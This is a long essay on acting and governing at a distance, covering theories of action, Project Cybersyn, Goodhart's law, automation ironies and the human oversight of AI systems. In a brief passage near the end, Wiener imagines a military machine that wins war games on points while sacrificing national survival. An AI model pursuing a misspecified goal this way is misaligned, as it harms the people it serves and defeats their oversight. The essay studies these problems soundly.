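A human king can neither be everywhere nor foresee everything. On Clarke's principle, he can act directly only on the people in the room with him, and messengers must do the rest. On Leibniz's, he would have to foresee every flood and bad harvest. A schedule fixed in advance would work no better than the heater's timer when someone opens a window. Leibniz's king instead educates his subjects, so they can see the river rising and build a dyke without waiting for orders, much as the chemist leaves a working controller beside the tank.

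If this king died in the night, his country would go on as before, which supports Clarke, but if he had never reigned, nobody would have known how to build the dyke, which supports Leibniz. Clarke is answering a question about what the king is doing now, and Leibniz one about what he has done. One test of whether the king still governs is what would happen if his subjects started to do something he would not want. He governs if he would notice and could stop them, even if he never has to, but if he could do nothing about it, he is king in name only, however good his schools were.

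Clarke also said that God governs the world without being its soul. He reasoned that a soul and a body affect each other because they are parts of one whole, whereas God acts on all things and nothing acts on him. More than two centuries later, Bateson argued that no part of a system can have unilateral control over the rest. Clarke would have agreed, which is why he held that God is not part of the world he governs.

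### An order at noon

Suppose a colonel decides at noon to destroy a bridge at midnight. In the simplest case, she sets a timer on the explosives herself and drives away. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1971), in *Agency*, gives an account of action on which her part is over once she has set the timer.

Davidson holds that an event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. If a man empties his cup on purpose, thinking the coffee in it is tea, then spilling the coffee is his action. He didn't mean to spill coffee, but he meant to empty the cup, and these are the same act. If someone jogs his hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not his action.

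One act can have many descriptions because we can describe it by its effects. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler. We can say that he moved his finger, turned on the light or alerted the prowler. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, since we can stretch the description to include more effects or squeeze it to include fewer. Davidson argued that the man performs only one action, whichever description we use.

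Davidson argued that all our actions are bodily movements, using the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Her killing him, he said, was the same action as moving her hand, because that movement was enough to cause his death and she had nothing further to do. He held that the death was an effect of the killing, not a part of it, because to kill someone is to do something that causes his death, and what she did was move her hand. He concluded: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In 1979 he added a note that this is misleading out of context. People do build dams and sink ships, but they do it by moving their bodies.

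So the colonel's act of destroying the bridge was her turning the dial at noon. The twelve hours and the distance she has driven since then separate that act from its effect. On this view, distance cannot separate anyone from a deed, because the deed is only the movement of the hand. The colonel stands in the same relation to the bridge as someone tying a shoelace does to the lace.

Some philosophers think this is wrong about where an action ends. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, considers a paralysed patient who tries to raise his arm and fails. The patient's body, which is part of nature, did not respond, so it might be more accurate to say that we never do more than try. A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) instead places the end of the action further out. It describes skiing as a bodily activity that extends to the skis, rather than as leg movements that cause the skis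 to move. Walking, similarly, needs ground that pushes back.

The second view fits the skier better than it fits the colonel. A skier feels the snow through the skis and adjusts constantly, as a crane operator adjusts to a swinging load, but the colonel receives no feedback from the bridge after noon. If we want to say that some actions extend beyond the body, a working feedback loop seems a better reason than the fact alone that the body caused something. This reason would apply to the crane operator in the office as well as to the skier.

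### Whether she has destroyed it yet

At six in the evening people are still driving over the bridge, so the colonel has not destroyed it. Suppose she dies of a heart attack at seven. She does nothing at midnight, when her order is carried out, yet by morning it is true that she destroyed the bridge, and it is hard to say when she did.

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised this problem in "The Time of a Killing", also published in 1971. Bennett (1973) restates it in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* with a duel in which A shoots B at dawn and B dies of the wound at dusk. Saying that A killed B at dawn suggests that B died at dawn, while saying that A killed B at dusk suggests that A did something at dusk. Thomson concluded that no short answer is fully satisfactory. She also objected to Davidson's remark that Hamlet, in killing the king, avenges his own murder, and that he could not do this if he had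 not already been murdered. She was reluctant to accept that Hamlet fought an entire sword-fight after his own murder.

Bennett proposed that A performed one action, at dawn, which became a killing at dusk. Thomson had considered this and dismissed it as fanciful. Bennett replied that events often acquire new descriptions after they are over. Wagner's birth in 1813 became the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* when he composed the opera many years later. The law treats actions similarly. If A shoots B, the police may charge A with assault, and if B then dies, the charge changes to homicide although A has done nothing more.

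This seems to be the best way to keep what is right in Davidson's account. The colonel acted at noon, and at midnight her action became the destruction of a bridge. But someone can often call off an order or stop a timer, which isn't possible with a bullet. Bennett says of the duel that by noon nothing remained to be done, whereas the colonel, while she lives, can go back and stop the timer. If she hears at six that a hospital train will be on the bridge at midnight, she can't excuse herself by saying that her action ended six hours ago, because leaving the timer running is now a second decision. The longer the gap between an order and its execution, the more such decisions there may be, if news reaches her and she can still get a message back.

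### The sergeant's choice

Suppose a sergeant replaces the timer. At noon the colonel orders him to blow up the bridge at midnight, and at midnight he presses a plunger. With the timer there was one action, which had many descriptions. Now there are two actions, the colonel's at noon and the sergeant's at midnight, because the sergeant also does something intentionally.

This is true even if the colonel deceives the sergeant. Davidson describes an officer who presses a button to call for tea and unknowingly fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, though he didn't mean to. Likewise, if the colonel tells the sergeant that the explosives are dummies, the sergeant destroys the bridge without meaning to. We would blame the colonel and not the sergeant, but he is still an agent in a way that the timer is not. He would not have been an agent if he had tripped and fallen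 on the plunger.

Davidson is less sure what to say about the person who gives the order. In a footnote, he describes a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. He says that Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, but that we may or may not want to say Jones killed him. He holds as a general rule that agents cause whatever their actions cause. So if the order caused the shooting and the shooting caused the death, Jones caused the death. Anyone who denies this has to deny that causation always passes along such a chain, and Davidson leaves that possibility open.

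Part of the difficulty comes from the verbs we use. "Shoot" and "press" describe how someone did a thing, so they apply only to the person who did it that way, while "build" and "destroy" mainly describe the result. We say that Christopher Wren built St Paul's Cathedral, although masons laid the stones, and in the same sense we can say that the colonel destroyed the bridge. Plato's architect therefore does have a share in the work of building.

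But a person who gives an order has not done everything that the order helps to cause. Suppose the sergeant refuses the order, stays in the hut where the colonel posted him, and a week later blows up the bridge because a smuggler has bribed him. The colonel's order is still among the causes, since without it he would never have been near the explosives. Yet hardly anyone would say that she destroyed the bridge, because he was not acting on her order. When the result depends on another person's action, it matters whether that person made her purpose his reason for acting. This question does not arise with a timer, because a timer has no reasons.

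The sergeant also has to work out what the order means. Davidson lists misinterpreting an order among the things nobody can do intentionally, because a person who misinterprets one is trying to get it right. If the colonel writes "the north bridge" and the sergeant mistakes which one she means, he blows up the wrong bridge while trying to obey. Arendt complained that Plato had reduced action to the execution of orders. The sergeant's mistake suggests that the reduction is never complete, since even an obedient man has to think about what his superior wants.

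At five to midnight the sergeant may see refugees on the bridge, whom the colonel could not have foreseen at noon. If he presses the plunger anyway, he does so knowing something she did not, and he has to answer for it. She is still to blame for giving him no way to report back or no permission to wait. His responsibility can grow without reducing hers, because they are not dividing a fixed amount. If she had told him to go ahead whoever was on the bridge, she would have made that decision herself, and he would still have had to decide whether to obey.

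### A brain that works by radio

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), the brain giving the orders and the body carrying them out are far apart but belong to the same person. The Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead from deep under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead gives off radiation that harms only the brain, so surgeons move his brain to a tank in Houston, Texas, and connect it to his body by radio, nerve by nerve. When he wakes, he walks over to look at the tank. He tries to believe that he is floating inside it, being looked at by his own eyes, but he can't, and it still seems to him that he is outside, looking in.

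Dennett then wonders whether, if he robbed a bank in California, he would be tried there or in Texas, where his brain was. There is only one robber, because there is only one intention and one action. Treating the brain as a Texan criminal who directs an accomplice by radio would make the case resemble that of the colonel and her sergeant, but the body doesn't interpret its instructions and cannot refuse them.

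It is unclear from Davidson's theory where Dennett's robber acts. If actions are bodily movements, he acts in California. But Davidson also says that when a person does something that causes his finger to move, such as making an event occur in his brain, doing that is moving his finger. On this theory, the queen killed the king where she moved her hand, not where the poison took effect. By the same reasoning, the robber seems to move his finger in Texas, where his brain is, and the effects begin at the finger in California. There is no need to choose between the two locations for an ordinary person, whose brain and hand are less than a metre apart.

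The radio links fail one after another while Dennett is under Tulsa. He loses his hearing, then his voice, then the use of his limbs, and finally his sight. He had seemed to be underground in Oklahoma, but now he seems to be in Houston, without a body. His body stops when the links fail, whereas the colonel's sergeant could have carried on after the telephone line went dead, and a well-educated kingdom could outlast its king.

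Later he gets a new body and learns that engineers have built a computer copy of his brain. The copy receives the same signals from the body and produces the same responses, and a switch sets which one controls the body. At first he notices no difference when he flips the switch, so he cannot tell which one is in control. At the end of the story he flips it again, and someone else speaks through his mouth, greatly relieved. The brain and the copy had stopped producing the same responses, and the one without control had been deciding to do things and finding that the body did something else.

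## Governing people and institutions from afar

A health minister who wants shorter queues in emergency departments can't see the queues from the capital. Somebody in each hospital has to record when patients arrive and leave. The records go to officials who add them up, compare hospitals and decide which are too slow. The officials then send back a standard or an instruction, and the hospital staff work out how to comply.

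This is a feedback loop, and the records do the job of the telltales in Wiener's signal tower. But unlike railway switches, doctors and managers know what the minister is counting and have aims of their own.

### Bringing the coast to Lisbon

In *Science in Action*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that acting on distant places and people requires bringing them home in some form. That form must be mobile enough to travel, stable enough to arrive unchanged, and combinable with other records. Latour called a place that collects and works on such records a *centre of calculation*.

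A sea captain can bring home a story about a reef, but a mapmaker can't do much with it if the next captain tells it differently. If both captains record the reef's latitude and longitude, the mapmaker can mark it on a chart beside hundreds of other sightings. Even if he has never been to sea, he comes to know more coasts than any captain. The astronomer Tycho Brahe used the same method, sending printed forms to observers across Europe so he could compare their sightings with his own. Governments use it to measure the economy. They send every firm the same questionnaire, then combine the answers with customs and tax records to calculate figures such as the gross national product.

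Applying a calculation to a distant place is harder than collecting the data for it, because the calculation works only if conditions there match those assumed on paper. In 1980 planners in Athens finished designing a solar-powered village at Frangocastello in Crete. They had data on sunshine, weather, population, water and farming. When their engineers arrived to take over the land, the inhabitants were ready to fight them with rifles, because they thought the village was a disguised American atomic base. The inhabitants wanted three kilometres of asphalt road and a petrol station. The planners gave up. Latour describes such failures as a break in a network, but Ashby's description also fits, since the planners' list of variables left out what the villagers wanted.

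### A year and a half for an answer

Portugal's trade with India shows how much preparation control at a distance can take. Law (1986), in *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, describes a commission that King John II set up in 1484 to find a way of navigating outside European waters. European sailors found their position from coastlines and the depth of the sea, which was no help thousands of miles from land. The commission's method was to measure the height of the midday sun. It stripped the astrolabe, an astronomer's instrument, down to the parts that measure angles, and supplied a table of the sun's declination, its angular distance from the equator, for each day. It also wrote rules that a sailor could follow without knowing any astronomy. If the sun was north of the equator and shadows fell to the north, the rule was

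latitude = 90 − altitude + declination.

If the sun was 66 degrees above the horizon and its declination was 15 degrees, the ship was at 39 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. The navigator sailed north or south until he reached the latitude of his destination, then turned east or west until he saw land. A mistake of one degree put him about 111 kilometres out, enough to miss an island.

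Law calls the table "a kind of surrogate astronomer" because it let every ship use generations of astronomical observations without carrying an astronomer. He argues that long-distance control depends on documents, devices and drilled people that can travel, keep their form, exert force and return. The periphery should then respond to the centre "as it were mechanically".

The timetable made this impossible for most decisions. Ships left Lisbon in March or early April, reached Goa around the end of August, and set off home in December or January. They got back between mid-June and mid-September, so the king waited 15 to 18 months for the answer to an order. In a footnote, Law says that the Portuguese expected reliable communication about strategy but not about tactics, which they delegated. NASA divides decisions between Earth and Mars in much the same way. A commander in Goa who chose his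 own tactics was not responding mechanically, so the footnote qualifies Law's main claim considerably. *The Carreira da Índia*, a study of the route, stresses the ships' wear and technical limitations.

Law wants to describe people, texts and devices in the same terms. This works well for explaining how a ship found its latitude, but less well for explaining why the captain brought its cargo of spices home. As Latour points out, the captain could sell the spices elsewhere and keep the money. The king therefore also needed contracts, witnesses, oaths and account books to keep captains loyal, a problem he did not have with instruments such as the astrolabe.

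### Governing through other people's choices

A ruler can also try to get people to want what he wants, or at least to calculate in his terms. Rose and Miller (1992), in *Political Power beyond the State*, call this "government at a distance". They say in a note that they adapted the idea of action at a distance from Latour and his colleague Michel Callon, and they take the centre of calculation from Latour. Their broad sense of "government", which includes any attempt to shape how people behave, comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault.

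Liberal governments treat the family and the firm as private, but they depend on what happens in both. Rose and Miller argue that these governments manage both without ending their independence, by relying on doctors, accountants, social workers and other experts who teach people to manage themselves. They call the result "regulated autonomy". For example, a manager whose firm has to keep standard accounts can see which of its activities lose money, and may close them without being ordered to. On this view, requiring people to keep records and count things is itself a way of governing them.

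Rose and Miller's main example is Britain's National Health Service. In the 1950s its hospitals had 14 regional boards, 36 boards for teaching hospitals and about 380 management committees. The Ministry of Health lacked basic information about how many doctors there were and where they worked. It sent out about 120 circulars a year, which hospitals could ignore, and doctors largely decided what the service did. In the 1960s the ministry tried to make hospitals easier to compare, and spending on studies of their efficiency rose from £18,000 in 1963–64 to £250,000 in 1966–67. For years this made little difference. Later, hospitals had to put a price on everything from operations to laundry. According to Rose and Miller, managers could then challenge doctors in terms that doctors did not control, and power began to flow from the cabinet office to the operating theatre rather than the reverse.

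The method resembles that of Leibniz's king, who educated his subjects so well that he never had to correct them. But Rose and Miller don't think it works smoothly. They write that people in these networks "are not faithful relays" and use whatever resources they have for their own purposes. They also say that they study how authorities thought about governing, and do not try to explain how social life really was. Their history therefore shows clearly what officials were attempting, but it is weaker evidence that new accounts, rather than tighter budgets or new laws, changed who made the decisions.

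### Cybersyn

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the Chilean government, wrote to the British cybernetician Stafford Beer for advice. President Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry so quickly that it had trouble managing what it owned. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the system that Beer and a Chilean team began to work on that November.

The national computer centre could spare time on only one mainframe, but the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines, which send typed messages over a network. The team used these to connect factories to the computer. Each factory was to send a few numbers every day, such as its output, raw material use and number of absent workers, according to Wikipedia's *Project Cybersyn*. Engineers visited the factories to choose which numbers to send and decide the normal range for each.

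The software then had to determine whether an unusual number was a passing accident or the start of a lasting change. Suppose a cement works that normally makes 100 tonnes a day reports 80, and that nine out of ten such falls last only a day. The chance of another low figure on each following day is 1 in 20 after a one-day fall and 19 in 20 after a lasting one. The probability of a lasting problem is then 10% on the first low day, 68% after a second in a row and 98% after a third. The real program used a more elaborate method based on the same principle, and also checked for steady trends.

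Beer wanted managers to run their own factories and the centre to step in only when they failed to solve a problem. He accepted Ashby's argument that a controller needs enough responses to match the disturbances it faces, and no office in Santiago could have a response for every broken machine in Chile. When the software found a problem, it was supposed to alert the factory first and give the managers time to solve it.

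In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that the staff who ran the system bypassed this safeguard by alerting the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. The software also failed at its main task, because the numbers took so long to reach the computer and return that the warnings came too late to be useful. Busy managers therefore had little reason to send figures promptly, which must have made the delay worse.

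The telex network proved more useful than the software. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike intended to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the network to find out which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were running short, and which trucks it could still use. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. One official claimed that it helped the government use about 200 trucks to supply the capital while 40,000 drivers were on strike. But Shalizi points out that the government used the telexes only to send messages, without the statistical software or the operations room. The strike ended when Allende brought generals into his cabinet.

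Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure how much the system helped. The strike cut industrial output by about 9%. Using a model of how much each of 20 sectors depended on trucks, Edwards found that the four sectors the government had given priority outperformed the model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. About one in ten random choices of four sectors would show as large an advantage over the rest, so the result may have been luck. Food and drink, which most needed coordination, got no measurable protection. The sectors that did well also tended to have state owners, simple supply chains or help from the army, so it is hard to tell how much of their performance was due to the network.

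Allende's opponents called Cybersyn a new form of surveillance that would increase government control. Beer said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and he wanted workers to design the models of their own factories. His defenders still take this view. Metaphorum's *Cybersyn* (2019) says the whole point was to encourage autonomy at every level. Shalizi replies that engineers chose the measurements, managers sent them, and ordinary workers had almost no part in it.

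The critics are right about how the system worked in practice. Managers kept the daily running of their factories, but whether they had a chance to solve a problem before the centre heard about it depended only on when the staff passed on a message. The charge of surveillance seems exaggerated for a system that handled a few production figures late, though a faster system could have deserved it more. Figueroa (2023), in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, reviews a podcast in which the writer Evgeny Morozov compares Cybersyn's architecture with that of Operation Condor, a campaign of repression by South American dictatorships. Figueroa concludes that the same technology can serve completely different political goals. Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before anyone could see what a finished Cybersyn would have done.

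### When people respond to the measure

Shalizi also noticed a problem that Medina's history does not mention. If Cybersyn had become important, factory managers, unlike thermometers, would have had reasons to send false figures, such as hiding a failure or getting an easier target.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The Bank had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but the relationship became unreliable when the Bank began to depend on it.

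In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why this can happen even if nobody cheats. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a model based on how they behaved under one policy may not predict how they will behave under another. Suppose unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For years inflation has varied around 2%, and everybody has expected 2%. An economist who studies the records will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government therefore raises inflation to 6%, hoping to reduce unemployment from 6% to 4%. At first it does. But when employers and unions come to expect 6%, the term in brackets returns to zero and unemployment goes back to 6%, now with higher inflation. The rule itself never changed. The economist's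 mistake was to treat expected inflation as fixed, when it depended on the policy.

England's four-hour target for emergency departments shows how people can change the way they work in response to a measure. The government told hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of their arrival. From 2004 it required them to do this for 98% of patients, and in 2010 it lowered the figure to 95%. A department can meet the target by treating people faster, but it can also send a doubtful case to a ward just before the four hours are up. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target gives staff no reason to hurry, because the case counts as a failure however much longer the patient waits.

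The same target can therefore distort some decisions and still shorten waits. Goodhart's observation is a good reason to check a measure against something else, such as deaths, but it doesn't show that measuring is useless. A target also doesn't provide the beds or doctors needed to meet it, so a hospital with too few may miss it however hard the staff try.

### Whether anyone can steer a society

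In Germany, theorists argued about whether governments can steer society at all. Mayntz, in *Steering*, explains that after the Second World War many German political scientists pictured the state as society's control centre. In their view, the state had a goal, instruments such as laws, and a group of people whose behaviour it wanted to change. When ambitious reforms failed in the 1970s, researchers first blamed bad information and poor administration, then resistance from the people concerned. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought it was a mistake to picture the state as a control centre.

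Luhmann held that a modern society consists of several systems, each of which produces its operations from its earlier ones. He took this idea from the biologist Maturana, who had described living cells in a similar way. The economy consists of payments, and each payment makes others possible. Politics consists of decisions that bind everybody. Passing a tax on pollution is a political operation, and it enters the economy only as a cost. If the tax is 20 euros a tonne and cleaning up costs 30, a firm will pay the tax and go on polluting. Luhmann concluded that politics can steer only itself, and that other systems react to its decisions through their own operations.

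The political scientist Fritz Scharpf replied that only actors steer, not systems. Ministries, unions, central banks and companies are identifiable actors, and they can deal with more than one system at a time. A finance ministry, for example, understands both votes and prices. Scharpf also thought that how well such actors steer could only be learned from experience. He had compared Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany during the economic troubles of the 1970s and found that their results differed, partly because their governments, unions and central banks worked together in different ways. If steering were impossible in principle, these differences would be hard to explain.

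Mayntz, who worked with Scharpf, adds that the state keeps special powers even when it lets an industry regulate itself. It can usually refuse to approve the industry's rules, and it can pass a law if the industry does too little. This threat, the "shadow of hierarchy", encourages quarrelling groups to compromise.

Scharpf has the better argument, though Luhmann's premise may well be true. A heated room also responds in its own terms, since heat flows through its walls according to physical laws that no thermostat can alter, but the thermostat still controls the temperature. If the government raises its pollution tax to 40 euros, the firm will find it cheaper to clean up. If a boom later increases pollution and the government raises the tax until pollution falls again, it passes Powers's test for control. The government needs to know roughly how firms respond, but it doesn't have to perform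 an economic operation in Luhmann's sense. Goodhart and Lucas raise a stronger objection to this kind of control than Luhmann does, because they give reasons why that knowledge may fail just when the government relies on it.

But controlling pollution is a much smaller task than steering a society. Mueller, in *Control*, objects to the image of society as a spaceship with a pilot, which the designer Buckminster Fuller made popular in the 1960s. Unlike a company, which may have one well-defined objective, a society contains many people and organisations with different goals, and they all do some of the steering. Mueller thinks that Beer, like the American Technocrats and some socialist planners before him, ignored this. Beer designed a dial that citizens could turn to show how happy they were with the government, but Mueller points out that Beer never settled how the government would have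 to respond.

A simple case shows what happens when several controllers pursue different goals. Put a heater set to 22 degrees and a cooler set to 18 in the same room, and let each work in proportion to its own error. If *x* is the temperature,

d*x*/d*t* = (22 − *x*) + (18 − *x*).

The two devices run continuously against each other, and the room settles at 20 degrees, which neither is set to. Someone who saw only the steady temperature might look for a thermostat set to 20. Hospital waiting times may likewise stay steady for years at a level nobody chose, because a ministry presses for speed while doctors insist on caution.

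Mueller's objection therefore counts against the idea that a government steers society as a whole, but not against the idea that it controls particular things. Even then, others may contest that control.

### How far the minister is separate

The minister is far from the hospitals and linked to them by records and instructions, but each affects how the other behaves. She acts differently if the waiting figures rise, and the hospitals act differently if she changes the target. A nurse can ignore the minister for an hour, just as Simon's caretaker could ignore the far room, but over a year neither the nurse nor the minister can ignore the other. The dependence is also closer than between a thermostat and a room, because a room responds only to the heat it receives, whereas hospital staff respond to the rule by which the minister will judge them. If she redesigns that rule, she also changes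 how the hospitals behave, and so perhaps what her figures mean.

In a democracy, people also choose who governs them. Mayntz criticises theories of steering for neglecting this and assuming that governments pursue the public interest. An elected government resembles the regulators inside a bacterium, because the system it regulates produces and sustains it. Unlike a bacterium, voters can replace the regulator because they dislike its goals.

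Governments most often claim to be separate from what they control when it comes to responsibility. Rose and Miller observed that the reforms of the 1980s tried to free the state from direct control over hospitals and businesses and from responsibility for what they did. Yet Rose and Miller thought that the new accounts made hospitals easier to govern. A minister who sets a target, chooses the measure and decides the budget can't fairly say that a bad result is a local matter. A manager who falsifies waiting times is responsible for the lie, but a minister who set a target the hospital could not meet and threatened to dismiss anyone who missed it must answer for doing so, even if she never asked anyone to lie.

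## Handing control to machines

By the end of the 1950s, IBM had a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the man who wrote it. The program scored each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and periodically adjusted the weights of these factors to fit the games it had won. The programmer had chosen the factors but could no longer predict how the program would play.

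A minister puzzled by a hospital's figures can ask the manager to explain them. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the user of a fast machine may not understand what it is doing until it has finished.

### When criticism comes too late

Wiener argued that people cannot always interfere with a machine just because they made it. He accepted that we may eventually be able to understand any machine we build, but that understanding may come too late to prevent harm, just as a driver may react too late to stop a car from hitting a wall.

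An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to press it. Without that information, the user is like Wiener's patient who could not pick up a pencil. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, it has 1.8 million unsold bottles by then. A weekly count would have limited the surplus to about 70,000. Stopping the machines in a minute instead of an hour would have prevented only about 400 unsold bottles.

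Wiener concluded that if users cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Machinery then kills his son at work, and the son's employer pays him that sum. Wiener feared that a military machine could produce a similar outcome. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

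The warning applies to machines that are too fast to interrupt and whose effects nobody can undo. It does not apply to the checkers program, because a lost game did no harm and its programmer could change it before the next one. The more time people have to notice and reverse a mistake, the less perfectly they need to state the machine's purpose beforehand. Without that time, they have to foresee everything, like Leibniz's watchmaker.

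Wiener didn't think that cleverer machines would remove the difficulty. He wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and also completely obedient, two demands that conflict. Similarly, the colonel's sergeant needed intelligence to work out which bridge she meant, but that intelligence also enabled him to question the order.

### What happens to the person watching

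Factories and airlines mostly dealt with imperfect machines by keeping a person beside them, ready to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this works less well than it sounds. She noticed that designers who thought operators unreliable automated as much as they could and left the rest to the operator, who usually had to watch the automatic controller and step in when it failed.

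Taking over from an automatic controller requires practice. Experienced operators can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the process run automatically may have become a beginner again. She has to wait to see what each action does, and if the process starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction.

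An operator's knowledge fades too. When she faces an unfamiliar fault, she has to work out a response from what she knows about the process, which people learn mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of supervisors would never have had that experience.

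An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing in the last few minutes. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The automatic controller has usually failed because something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill than normal when she has less.

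Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

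If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, even an attentive operator cannot confirm each decision as the computer makes it. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the company installed the computer because the operator's judgement was not good enough.

### How a controller can hide a fault

Bainbridge also saw that a good automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose the cruise control that keeps a running total of past errors has a reference speed of 65 miles per hour, the engine slowly wears out, and the throttle cannot open beyond 10 degrees.

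| Speed gained per degree of throttle | Throttle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.5 degrees | 65 mph |
| 8 mph | 8.1 degrees | 65 mph |
| 6.5 mph | 10 degrees | 65 mph |
| 6 mph | 10 degrees | 60 mph |

A driver who watches only the speedometer sees nothing wrong until the engine has lost 35% of its strength. By then the throttle is fully open, and the controller cannot add power on the next hill. A driver working the pedal would have felt it sinking for months. The feedback that lets a designer work with less knowledge of the engine also leaves the driver knowing less about it. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system report unusual movements of this kind and that any failure be obvious.

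Her other remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where stopping a process is cheap and simple, it should stop automatically. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can stay in practice by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by training on a simulator. At one plant she knew, the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there to stop them. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

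### Taking over from an automatic driver

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car at five levels of automation. They worked alone at the lowest level. At the next three, a computer program advised them, acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed it. At the highest, it acted without them. When the program failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had been making every decision themselves. They had noticed the relevant facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. The declines were smaller among people who had kept some part in the decisions.

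An automated car keeps moving while its driver takes back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading a newspaper, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26. A system that allows only enough time for the typical driver would therefore give some drivers too little. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

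In the earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, most of which involved an urgent warning, the average takeover time was about three seconds. But drivers who take over quickly may not drive well at first. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more than those given seven. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steady their steering.

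People probably perform better in simulators than on the road, because a volunteer expects something to happen within the hour, while a driver on an ordinary commute may have gone months without a failure.

### Overseeing AI systems

Recent work on AI has found similar effects, though it tests different parts of Bainbridge's argument. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examines whether doctors lost skill after four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

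The fall was large and fast, and the doctors were experienced. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. The study also doesn't show how well the doctors did with the software on, which matters to a patient whose doctor will always have it.

A randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice an AI system's mistakes. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that the doctors were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85%, and those given flawed advice about 73%. The trial was small and did not test whether doctors do better with AI than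 without it. The results suggest that training people to be wary of a system's mistakes is not enough to make them catch them.

People seem to change how they supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that new users of its programming agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have become complacent, or they may have sensibly switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. The figures don't show which, because they don't include how many mistakes the users missed.

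### Whether anyone is responsible

It seems unfair to blame the person supervising a machine for a mistake she cannot catch. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines there may be nobody else to blame either.

Matthias began from the usual view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if the operator follows the manual and the machine still does something it shouldn't, and the operator is responsible if she ignores the manual. But a machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, and on the usual view neither is responsible. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he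 considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

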